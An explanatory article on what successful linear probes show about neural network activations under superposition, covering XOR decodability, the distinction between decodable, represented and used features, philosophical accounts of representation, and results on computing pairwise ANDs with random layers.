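# What successful linear probing does and does not show under superposition

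## Linear probes, features and superposition

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in French or a photograph contains a dog. Probing takes little compute and works on almost any network, so it has become a standard tool of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside trained models. It is less clear what a successful probe proves, because a network may carry a property without using it. Many networks also seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and computation in superposition can make properties readable even when nothing in training required them.

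### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The list at a given layer for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called activation space, so we can describe directions in that space and measure the angles between them.

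Most of the computing happens in neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Most of what follows uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function somewhere, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

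Language models are built as transformers, and most probing of them is done on a part of the transformer called the residual stream. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the model starts from a vector called the embedding, and every later layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The residual stream is the running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and each layer reads from it through one linear map and adds its output back through another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which is few compared with the number of neurons that add to it. A single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have added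 their output to the stream for every dimension it has.

### How a probe works

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked with image classifiers and fitted a separate small classifier at each layer, comparing the results to readings from thermometers at many different places. For a property that is either true or false, which in this field usually goes by the name of feature, their classifier reduces to logistic regression. One runs the network on a few thousand labelled inputs, stores the activation *h* that each produces at the chosen layer, and fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *c* so that

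$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the labels. The network's own weights stay as they were. The probe answers "true" whenever $w \cdot h + c$ is above zero, which means that it cuts activation space in two with a flat boundary, and *w*, the probe direction, is the direction at right angles to the cut. A neuron in the next layer also begins with a weighted sum of this kind. So whatever a linear probe can pick out, the network could in principle pick out in one step too, and this is much of the reason for keeping probes linear.

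Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The main risk is overfitting. The first layers of Inception v3, one of the image models that Alain and Bengio examined, each hold a few million numbers, and a probe with that many weights can memorise its training labels even if the activations are unrelated to them. The relevant score is therefore accuracy on held-out data, meaning inputs not used to fit the probe.

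In ResNet-50, a network trained to name the object in a photograph, the held-out error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. Later layers cannot add information about the input that earlier layers lacked, but they can put it into a form that a linear probe can use. Probe accuracy therefore depends on how the information is represented as much as on whether it is present.

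A smaller experiment in the same paper is harder to reconcile with treating probe scores as evidence of learning. Before a network for recognising handwritten digits had been trained at all, probe error fell from 8% to 2% as the image passed through its layers of random weights. Most of the gain came at the first ReLU.

### Features as directions

Why should a flat cut work at all? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature *i* has its own direction $w_i$ and the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value $f_i$ of its feature:

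$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Only this last step has to be linear, so the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They object, fairly, that many of these papers assume the hypothesis and never treat it as a claim that could be false. The strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is already known to be false, because some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, still holds but is little help in predicting whether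 the next feature someone probes will be one.

The result of linear probing also depends heavily on which feature the probe targets. The survey describes work on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes on the same network for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. If the researchers had tried only the first labelling, they might well have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

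Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, grants that linear probes work well but advises against building on the hypothesis. His main evidence is a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length when it is added to the model's activations. If a direction stood for one concept, lengthening the vector should give more of that concept, but here it gives a different one. This result concerns how a model uses a direction more than whether a probe can read it, but it is a reason not to infer how the model uses a direction from a probe's success in reading it.

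### More features than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so it could represent only *d* features if each needed a direction perpendicular to all the others. Superposition allows more features by letting their directions overlap slightly.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small example with three features in a plane. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, with 120° between any two, for instance (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow. Any two arrows have a dot product of −½, so when each feature is either 0 or 1, the readings are as follows.

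| Features that are on | Activation | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row should read 1, 0, 0. The two stray values of −½ are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another. In general the reading along $w_i$ is

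$$w_i \cdot h = (w_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

where the first term is the signal and the sum is interference. With a single feature on, the interference in this example is always negative, so a ReLU after the dot product removes it and all three features come back exactly, out of two dimensions. With two on, each comes back at half strength. With all three on, the arrows cancel, the activation is the same as for an empty input, and no reader of any kind can tell the two apart.

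How well this scheme works depends on how often features are on at the same time. If each of the three is on half the time, independently of the others, then half of all inputs have two or three on at once, and the scheme works poorly. If each is on one time in a hundred, only about three inputs in ten thousand have more than one on. Features that are mostly off are called sparse. Many plausible features are very sparse, because few sentences mention any given person or town.

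Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed that training produces such arrangements by itself. They trained small networks to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were always on, the network represented the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five, along overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never did this. Higher-dimensional spaces can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

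How well a linear probe can read a feature under superposition depends on the kind of probe. In the plane with three arrows, a classifier that calls feature 1 true whenever reading 1 exceeds ¼ is right for seven of the eight possible combinations, and wrong only when all three features are on. Linear regression, which has to predict the feature's value rather than just whether it passes a threshold, can do far worse. Shi and colleagues put two sparse features on a single line, pointing opposite ways. A ReLU reader recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but the best linear regression never explains more than half of the variance of either. So a low regression score does not show that a feature is missing.

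Researchers disagree about how much superposition real language models contain. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream of a model near full capacity but not among its neurons, where she thinks it would cause too much noise. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with several unrelated functions. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. These findings are about neurons, but probes usually read the residual stream,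 where the argument that crowding leads to superposition is strongest. The findings also leave open how much of the computation in such models uses shared neurons.

### XOR and the 75% ceiling

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the test case for what probes can decode by accident. The XOR of two features *a* and *b* is true when exactly one of them is true.

| *a* | *b* | *a* XOR *b* |
|---|---|---|
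| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Draw the four cases as the corners of a square, with *a* along one side and *b* along the other. The two true cases sit at opposite corners, and so do the two false ones, and no straight line puts one pair on one side and the other pair on the other. The algebra is short. A linear probe whose only inputs are *a* and *b* computes a score $s(a,b) = ua + vb + c$ and answers "true" when the score is positive. Whatever the weights,

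$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0) = u + v + 2c.$$

To get XOR right the probe would need both scores on the left to be zero or less and both on the right to be positive, and then the two sums could not be equal. At least one case must come out wrong. A probe that answers "*a* or *b*" gets the other three right, so with the four cases equally common the best possible accuracy is 75%. (The balance matters: if both features were true in only 5% of the data, the same probe would score 95%.)

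Extra dimensions do not help by themselves. Suppose the activation is a sum of a direction for *a*, a direction for *b* and other material that has nothing to do with either. Any linear probe on it still produces a score of the form above, plus noise, and the ceiling stands. To beat it, the activations must already contain something that depends on *a* and *b* jointly and not just additively. One neuron is enough: $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ equals 1 when both features are true and 0 otherwise, and

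$$a \text{ XOR } b = a + b - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The neuron in this formula computes "*a* and *b*", which might be useful to a network for many reasons. Computing it also makes the XOR linearly decodable, so a probe will find the XOR whether or not anything later in the network depends on it.

It is also not always obvious which feature is basic and which is the XOR. If *c* is the XOR of *a* and *b*, then *a* is equally the XOR of *b* and *c*. In the Othello network, for example, "black" is the XOR of "belongs to the player about to move" and "white is about to move" for any stone on the board. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy on whether a stone belongs to the player about to move, rather than on its colour, which a person looking at the board would call the simple property.

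Linear probes on language models can read XORs of unrelated features with accuracy far above the 75% ceiling. Mathematical work on computation in superposition gives reasons to expect this in networks that compute many things with few neurons. This raises the question of what a probe's success shows if a probe can read almost anything.

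## Decodable, represented and used

People who report a successful probe often fail to distinguish three claims. The weakest is that the feature is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from activations on held-out data. A stronger claim is that the network represents the feature, which requires something in the activations to have the function of standing for it. The third is that the network uses the feature, so that changing the information about it in the activations would change the network's later computation. A probe score is direct evidence only for the first. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels, with a successful probe near the bottom and causal use at the fifth.

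Machine learning researchers often use "representation" to mean simply an activation, as Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. In that sense, a network represents whatever a probe can read. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word in a more demanding sense, in which a representation is supposed to explain what a system does.

It is unsurprising that activations carry information about a feature. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, as long as they still determine which sentence went in. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can build, because a weaker one estimates that amount less well. One could equally conclude that the amount is the wrong thing to measure,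 since layers change the form of the information and only a restricted probe can measure form.

### Separable features and accurate readouts

"A linear probe can read it" has at least two exact meanings, which Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, define side by side. Write $h(x)$ for the activation on input *x*, and $f(x)$ for the value of the feature, 0 or 1. The network weakly linearly represents the feature if there is a vector *r* such that

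$$r \cdot h(x) < r \cdot h(x') \quad \text{whenever } f(x) = 0 \text{ and } f(x') = 1.$$

In other words, a flat boundary separates the false cases from the true ones, possibly with almost no room to spare. The network ε-linearly represents the feature if some readout, with a constant *c* allowed, comes within ε of the true value on every input:

$$|\,r \cdot h(x) + c - f(x)\,| < \varepsilon.$$

If ε is at most ½, the second definition implies the first, because one can set the threshold at ½. "Represents" is a purely geometric term here and does not imply that the representation has a function. Both definitions must hold for every input, whereas a probe's score is an average over a sample.

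The three arrows in a plane show the difference. If at most one feature is ever on, the best readout for feature 1 is $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{6}$, where $x_1$ is the activation's first coordinate. It gives 5/6 when the feature is on and 1/6 or −1/6 when it is off, an error of 1/6. If two features may be on together, the smallest possible error doubles to 1/3. A classifier gets every case right in both situations, so its accuracy does not reveal the larger error.

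The next layer is affected, though. Suppose it needs the AND of two features, and each has a readout accurate to within ε. The neuron from the XOR formula can compute it from the two readings $s_1$ and $s_2$, as $\text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1)$. Each reading is off by less than ε, and a ReLU never enlarges an error, so the result is within 2ε of the true AND. Subtracting this result from $s_1 + s_2$ once gives the OR, and subtracting it twice gives the XOR, both to the same accuracy. The error can double at each such step, so an ε of 0.01 could reach 0.64 after six steps. Hänni and colleagues therefore add error-correcting layers to their deeper constructions. They also use the ε definition to prove that a single layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs.

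Features that are only separable have no such guarantee. Hänni and colleagues state that there are two separable features whose AND cannot be made separable by a single layer of neurons of any width. Their example is a square of activations with coordinates from −1 to 1, where the features are "$x_1$ is above zero" and "$x_2$ is above zero". Points on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close, and a layer with finite weights gives such points nearly equal outputs, so it cannot separate true cases from false ones by any fixed margin.

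As printed, the example does not quite prove the theorem, because the definition of separability requires no margin. The quantity $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is the smaller of the two coordinates, and it is positive exactly when both features are true. Changing the first feature to "$x_1$ is zero or more" repairs the example. Suppose some readout of the next layer were higher on every true case than on every false one. The points with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 > 0$ are true cases with false cases arbitrarily close by, so the readout must take its lowest true value at all of them. Because the readout is continuous, it must have the same value at (0, 0), which contradicts the assumption because (0, 0) is a false case.

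On a finite dataset there is always some margin, and a wide enough layer can separate any labelling. In practice, then, the theorem is about how large the next layer's weights must be, since a narrower margin requires larger weights to separate the cases. A probe whose readings cluster tightly around two values is better evidence that the network could use a feature in later computation than an equally accurate probe whose readings cluster near the threshold.

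### Storing a feature and reading it back

The linear representation hypothesis is about how a network stores features, while a probe tests whether a linear map can recover them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the first property linear representation and the second linear accessibility, and show that one can hold without the other.

A linear probe can decode a feature along a different direction from the one in which the network stores it. Garg and colleagues use the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. If the network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), a probe along the "cat" direction also picks up 0.6 of every "happy". The probe vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", so it recovers "cat" perfectly despite pointing 37° away from the direction in which "cat" is stored. Probe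 vectors have to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' storage directions, and little else constrains them. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the storage directions are nearly parallel, yet every feature's probe vector is almost perpendicular to its own storage direction. This construction needs long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1, probe and storage directions must nearly coincide, but a trained probe need not have length 1.

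The two properties also differ in how many dimensions they need. Suppose a layer has to store *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. If a single linear map has to recover every feature on every such input, the number must grow nearly as fast as $k^2$, so ten times as many active features need roughly a hundred times as many dimensions instead of roughly ten times as many. Recovering one feature with a single probe on ordinary data is easier than this. Still, a network may well store features linearly that no linear probe can read accurately.

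Accessibility without representation is possible as well, and XOR is an example. Let the activation be a sum of three directions, for *a*, for *b* and for "*a* and *b*". There is no direction for the XOR in this sum, yet a linear probe reads it perfectly as *a* + *b* − 2(*a* and *b*). One might hope to conclude that the network represents the AND and that the XOR is a by-product. But the same activation can be rewritten as

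$$h = a\left(w_a + \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{and}}\right) + b\left(w_b + \tfrac{1}{2}w_{\text{and}}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}(a \text{ XOR } b)\, w_{\text{and}}$$

and now the XOR has a direction and the AND is the by-product. Sparsity gives some reason to prefer the first description. If *a* and *b* are rare, the AND is almost always off, while the XOR comes on every time exactly one of them does. Linearity by itself cannot decide between the two, so an account of representation needs something besides geometry.

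### What philosophers add

Harding proposes three conditions for representation, as building blocks for a theory and not as a definition. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

A probe can show that a feature is decodable, and its average loss sets a lower limit on how much information the activations carry about that feature. For example, a feature that is true half the time has one bit of entropy, so if a probe's held-out loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it. To test whether the model uses the information, Harding describes an ideal intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties unchanged. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse.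 A probe is plausible if it could stand in for what the later layers do with the activation, which is a much narrower role than locating the layers where information is easy to extract.

The third condition distinguishes a network that misrepresents a property from one that has no information about it. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone suggests it took "waltzes" for a verb. If BERT's activations carry no information about parts of speech, this explanation is not worth testing. If they do, one can push the activation for "waltzes" towards "noun", leave the rest alone, and see whether the judgement improves. An improvement would show that the network had made the mistake, whereas a probe's answer of "verb" would not, because the probe itself could be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*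 (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Representations can be mistaken, so representing something cannot be the same as carrying information in his sense. Probes measure a statistical kind of information, which does allow for errors.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to two parts of Harding's account. Harding ties representation to a particular task, and Yetman thinks this gives up too much explanatory power. A map of Toronto, for example, helps to explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not just from the station to one shopping centre. Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation condition. A map that gets everything but the highways wrong still serves a driver who keeps to the highways, and an accurate map read upside down reliably leads to failure.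 These examples are a good argument against equating misrepresentation with failure, but a weaker one against the condition itself, which requires only that error be possible.

Yetman's own account gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, though perhaps not necessary. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The last condition rules out states that merely carry information. A printed map carries information about which ink the factory had in stock, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so the map does not represent the ink.

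The weak point in the argument is the step from decodable to exploitable. Yetman argues that if a small linear probe can learn to read a feature, a large network surely can, just as an adult can follow clues that a child can follow. This shows that a network could have *learned* to read the feature. But a trained network's later layers have fixed weights, and fitting a probe afterwards does not show whether those weights respond to the feature.

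Belief is a more demanding case. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal marker of truth would deserve the name, and propose four standards, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** Readings are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** Readings respect logic and survive rewording. A model that scores high on "Paris is in France" should score low on "Paris is not in France".
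- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model draws on the marker, in the way that suits a belief, when it produces text.

Herrmann and Levinstein show how little the accuracy of a probe trained on labelled statements can establish on its own. Earlier probes for truth had scored over 80% on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated versions of the sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because judgments of what most Westerners believe can be about as consistent as judgments of what is true.

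Uniformity is the standard most open to objection. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on pragmatic grounds, because a marker that changed form with every topic would be of little use to anyone trying to read it. But this concerns the reader's convenience, and a model could track truth piecemeal and still rely on it heavily. They accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. The accuracy standard has a related problem, as it makes a model with consistent but mostly false beliefs hard to recognise. Yetman finds the use standard too loose because it does not say what kind of causal role counts. Part of this looseness comes from the nature of belief. Grammatical number has a predictable effect on the next verb, while a true belief helps with both honest and deceptive answers, so there is no single change in output to look for.

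### Three test cases

A probe can decode a feature that the model does not track if that feature coincides perfectly with one it does track. Suppose a model tracks whether people widely believe a statement, and in the probing data every widely believed statement is true and every other one is false. The labels for "true" and "widely believed" are then identical, so the probes are identical too, and truth is perfectly decodable in that data. Intervening on the activations does not help, because whatever removes one feature removes the other. Harding accepts that if no one can change one property while controlling for the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents. New data can separate truth from wide belief if it includes cases where they differ, such as popular misconceptions. No data can separate properties that coincide in every possible input, such as having three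 sides and having three angles. Yetman replies that a probe for the wrong member of such a pair has still found something. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet later areas process their firing as information about objects. Yetman's point is fair, but it helps only when the correlation holds in the situations one cares about.

The second case is an XOR that no later layer uses. Let *a* be "the text is in French" and *b* "the text mentions a dog", and suppose that later layers depend on *a*, on *b* and on their AND. A probe reads the XOR. Because the XOR equals *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*), it is readable to within 4ε if the other three are readable to within ε. So neither the stricter of the two linear definitions nor the information condition excludes it. Harding's test for use can't be applied, because it requires changing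 the XOR reading without changing the readings for *a*, *b* and the AND, which is impossible here. A cruder intervention that damaged the XOR reading by damaging the AND would be worse than none, since it would harm the output and make the XOR look useful.

Yetman's requirement of behaviour related to the feature seems to handle this case, with the XOR in place of the ink, but only if "related" means more than correlated, since any behaviour that depends on the AND is also correlated with the XOR. The misrepresentation condition is useful here after all, because it distinguishes the AND from the XOR. An error about the AND can make the output worse, and correcting it helps. Once any errors about *a*, *b* and the AND are corrected, there is no separate error about the XOR left to correct. On that ground one can say that the XOR is decodable but that the network neither represents nor uses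 it.

In the third case, the network stores a feature that no later layer reads. This could easily happen in a residual stream, because layers add to the stream and need not erase anything. An early layer might write that the subject of a sentence is plural, a middle layer might use this to choose the verb, and the information might then stay in the stream to the end. A probe near the last layer would succeed, but removing the feature there would change nothing, while removing it before the middle layer would change the verb. Anyone claiming that a network uses a feature therefore has to specify where in the network it is used.

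Whether the last layers still *represent* the plural subject depends on the theory of representation. They do not under Harding's second condition, but philosophers who stress what produced a state rather than what uses it could say that they do, just as an unopened letter still has content. Yetman's objection to tying representation to a task also applies, because later layers that don't use a feature on one kind of prompt may use it on another. Showing that a feature is unused would therefore require testing much more than a single task.

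Some applications of probing don't require knowing whether the model represents or uses the probed feature. A company that wants to flag requests about weapons can train a probe on a model's activations and judge it by its errors on held-out requests. A probe that detects a correlated feature is good enough, provided that the correlation also holds for requests received after deployment.

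## Mathematical results on what a linear probe can read out

Storing two features along their own directions does not make their XOR linearly readable. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly (75%), and a linear readout of the XOR value has a largest error of at least ½. Both limits hold because a linear readout's values for the two cases where XOR is false have the same sum as its values for the two cases where XOR is true. If all four values were within ε of the true XOR, the first sum would be at most 2ε and the second at least 2 − 2ε, so ε must be at least ½. A readout that ignores the activation and always returns ½ already achieves this minimum error.

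AND is easier to read out linearly. The same comparison of sums shows that the error must be at least ¼ on some input. The readout $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b) - \tfrac{1}{4}$ achieves this bound, with readings of −¼, ¼, ¼ and ¾, so a threshold at ½ classifies every case correctly. A probe for "the text is in French and mentions a dog" can therefore succeed even if no neuron has computed the AND of the two features.

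The identity *a* XOR *b* = *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*) connects the two cases. Put the linear approximation of AND into it and everything cancels:

$$a + b - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b) - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If *a* and *b* are exactly readable, their XOR becomes readable once the error in their AND drops below ¼, which requires a nonlinear step. The XOR's error can be up to four times the largest error in *a*, *b* and their AND, so if all three errors are below ⅛, a threshold at ½ gets every XOR right.

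ANDs can be read out in this simple way even under heavy superposition. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store *m* features along random directions, with *k* on at a time. They give every pair of features its own unit, which adds the two readings and compares the sum with a threshold, and they calculate how many dimensions the storage needs. When *k* is very small compared with *m*, the required numbers of dimensions are as follows.

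| Requirement | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong ANDs goes to zero | 16 *k* log *m* | 4 *k* log *m* |
| Every AND is right with high probability | 8 *k* log *m* | 2 *k* log *m* |

For a million features with ten on at once, the fuller formula for the bottom right entry gives about 1,400 dimensions, enough for all 500 billion pairs. The best threshold lies above 3/2 because far more pairs can produce a false alarm than a miss. In this example, about ten million pairs have exactly one feature on, and 45 have both. The rows differ because the ANDs share readings. If one feature's reading is far off on some input, every AND that involves the feature is at risk, so errors are rare but come in large batches, which raises the expected number of errors. These results don't cover XOR, since no threshold on a sum of readings computes it.

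### Four neurons

A layer of four ReLU neurons without biases is enough to make XOR readable by a linear probe if the neurons' weights on *a* and *b* are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| *a* | *b* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | ½(1st + 2nd − 3rd − 4th) | 3rd + 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
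| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second column from the right is AND, and the last column is XOR. Both are linear readouts of the same four numbers.

The second neuron is needed when other features are on as well. Suppose these features add the same amount *z* to each neuron's input before the ReLU. If *a* or *b* is off, the AND readout is still exactly zero for any *z*, because the neurons cancel in pairs. If both are on, the readout is 1 − |*z*|/2 when |*z*| is below 2, and zero otherwise. Such a background can therefore weaken or erase the signal, but it can't cause a false positive. The simple XOR readout is less robust, because with *z* = 1 and both features off, the third and fourth neurons add up to 2 instead of 0. Reading XOR against a background therefore requires the identity, which combines the AND readout with separate readouts of *a* and *b*.

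### Every pair at once

Hänni and colleagues ask how many neurons it takes to do this for all pairs of features at once. In their universal-AND task, a single layer of *d* ReLU neurons receives *m* true-or-false features, of which at most *s* are on. For each of the *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, some linear readout of the neurons' outputs must be within ε of the pair's AND on every allowed input. Using one neuron per pair solves the task exactly, but takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

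Their cheaper solution has each neuron read a random subset of the features. Each weight is 1 with a small probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and every bias is −1. A neuron then outputs the number of its features that are on, minus one, and stays at zero unless at least two of them are on. To read the AND of "French" and "dog", one averages the outputs of all neurons that happen to read both. What the average comes to depends on the input:

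- **Both are on.** Each neuron in the average outputs 1, plus 1 for every other active feature that it reads. The expected reading is 1 + (*s* − 2)*p*.
- **One is on.** A neuron outputs something only if it also reads another active feature. The expected reading is (*s* − 1)*p*.
- **Neither is on.** A neuron has to read two other active features, so the expected reading is only about (*sp*)²/2.

With ten features on and *p* = 1%, these come to about 1.08, 0.09 and 0.005, which are easy to tell apart. On average, $dp^2$ neurons read any given pair of features, so a smaller *p* reduces the interference further but leaves few or no neurons that read both. Hänni and colleagues choose $p = \log^2 m / \sqrt{d}$, which leaves about $\log^4 m$ neurons for each pair and makes the error shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. A width of order $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ is then enough. This width grows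 only as a power of $\log m$, while the number of pairs grows as $m^2$.

For 1,000 features, though, $\log^8 m$ is about five million, ten times the number of pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons. The proof is designed to establish the rate of growth, not to minimise the number of neurons, but a more careful count is not very encouraging either. The unsigned notes *Computation in Superposition* try the construction on 500 neurons and 4,000 features, with 10 to 20 features active at once. Each neuron would have to read more than 18% of the features to cover every pair, but well under 5–10% to keep interference low. At 3%, interference is tolerable, but 64% of pairs share no neuron.

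In a real network, the inputs would also be in superposition, which adds more noise. Each neuron then receives estimates of about *mp* features, each off by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If these errors have random signs, they add up to about $\sqrt{mp/d}$, which stays below 1 only while *m* is less than about $d^{1.5}$. So *m* features need a width of about $m^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 neurons for a million features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives $m^{2/3}$, but their theorem states $m^{1/2}$, which this construction does not seem to support.

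### Random weights do it too

The random subsets are still a deliberate design, but the most important result for probing is that no design is needed. Hänni and colleagues prove that if the weights of a wide layer are all drawn from a normal distribution and the biases are set to zero, as they might be before training, then with probability close to 1 a linear probe can read every pairwise AND to within ε.

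The readout works like the one for four neurons. For any two features, the neurons of a random layer fall into four groups of roughly equal size, according to the signs of their weights on those features. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have different signs, and rescales the total.

If *b* is off, a neuron's weight on *b* doesn't affect its output. Half of the neurons then get a plus sign and half a minus sign regardless of their output, so the total is close to zero. The same holds if *a* is off. If both are on, two weights of the same sign reinforce each other and two of opposite sign partly cancel, so the summed input varies more across the same-sign neurons. Because a ReLU cuts off only the negative side, more variation means a higher average output, and these neurons, which get the plus sign, make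 the total positive. Adding up the outputs by the sign of each neuron's weight on *a* alone gives a readout for *a*, and likewise for *b*. Combining these three readouts gives the XOR as well.

How wide such a layer has to be depends heavily on how many features are on. The other active features act like the background *z* and weaken the signal. With weights of variance 1, a neuron's average signed contribution to a true AND is about $0.25/\sqrt{s}$, while individual contributions fluctuate by about $\sqrt{s/2}$. After averaging over *d* neurons and rescaling so that a true AND reads 1, the typical error is about

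$$2.8\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With ten features on and 10,000 neurons, this error is 0.28. Reducing it to 0.1 takes nearly 80,000 neurons, and doubling the number of active features would quadruple the width needed. (The appendix of Hänni and colleagues gives an error of order $\sqrt{s/d}$, which seems to omit dividing by the signal, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{s}$. Their main theorem treats *s* as a constant, so the omission would not affect it.) A trained probe can improve on these figures because it can learn better weights than plus and minus one.

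The theorem assumes sparse inputs. It is also asymptotic, so it guarantees nothing at any particular width. Another version covers inputs in superposition if all activations have nearly the same length. In that version, the number of features can grow as any fixed power of the width. Hänni and colleagues note the similarity to older universality results for random networks, which cover the case of fewer features than dimensions. The theorem also makes it less surprising that Alain and Bengio's probes improved across the layers of an untrained digit classifier, with most of the improvement at the first ReLU.

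### From a random layer to a trained model

Hänni and colleagues infer that a probe may detect concepts that a network never uses in later computation. They suggest this as an explanation for Sam Marks's finding that probes can read arbitrary XORs from language models, and they extend the warning to the features that sparse autoencoders find. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches activations for feature directions without labels.)

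The theorem disproves the general rule that a network must have learned to compute a function if a linear probe can read it. The counterexample is a layer that has learned nothing, from which a linear probe can still read the function.

The theorem does not show how often this happens in trained models, and training could easily make it rarer. Incidental XORs depend on neurons that mix unrelated features. If every neuron read only features from one topic, the layer's output would be the sum of a part that depends only on *a* and a part that depends only on *b*, and the 75% ceiling would apply again. The recent evidence that most neurons have one main function is therefore directly relevant but not conclusive, since such a neuron may still have small weights on many other features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in small networks trained on the universal-AND task.

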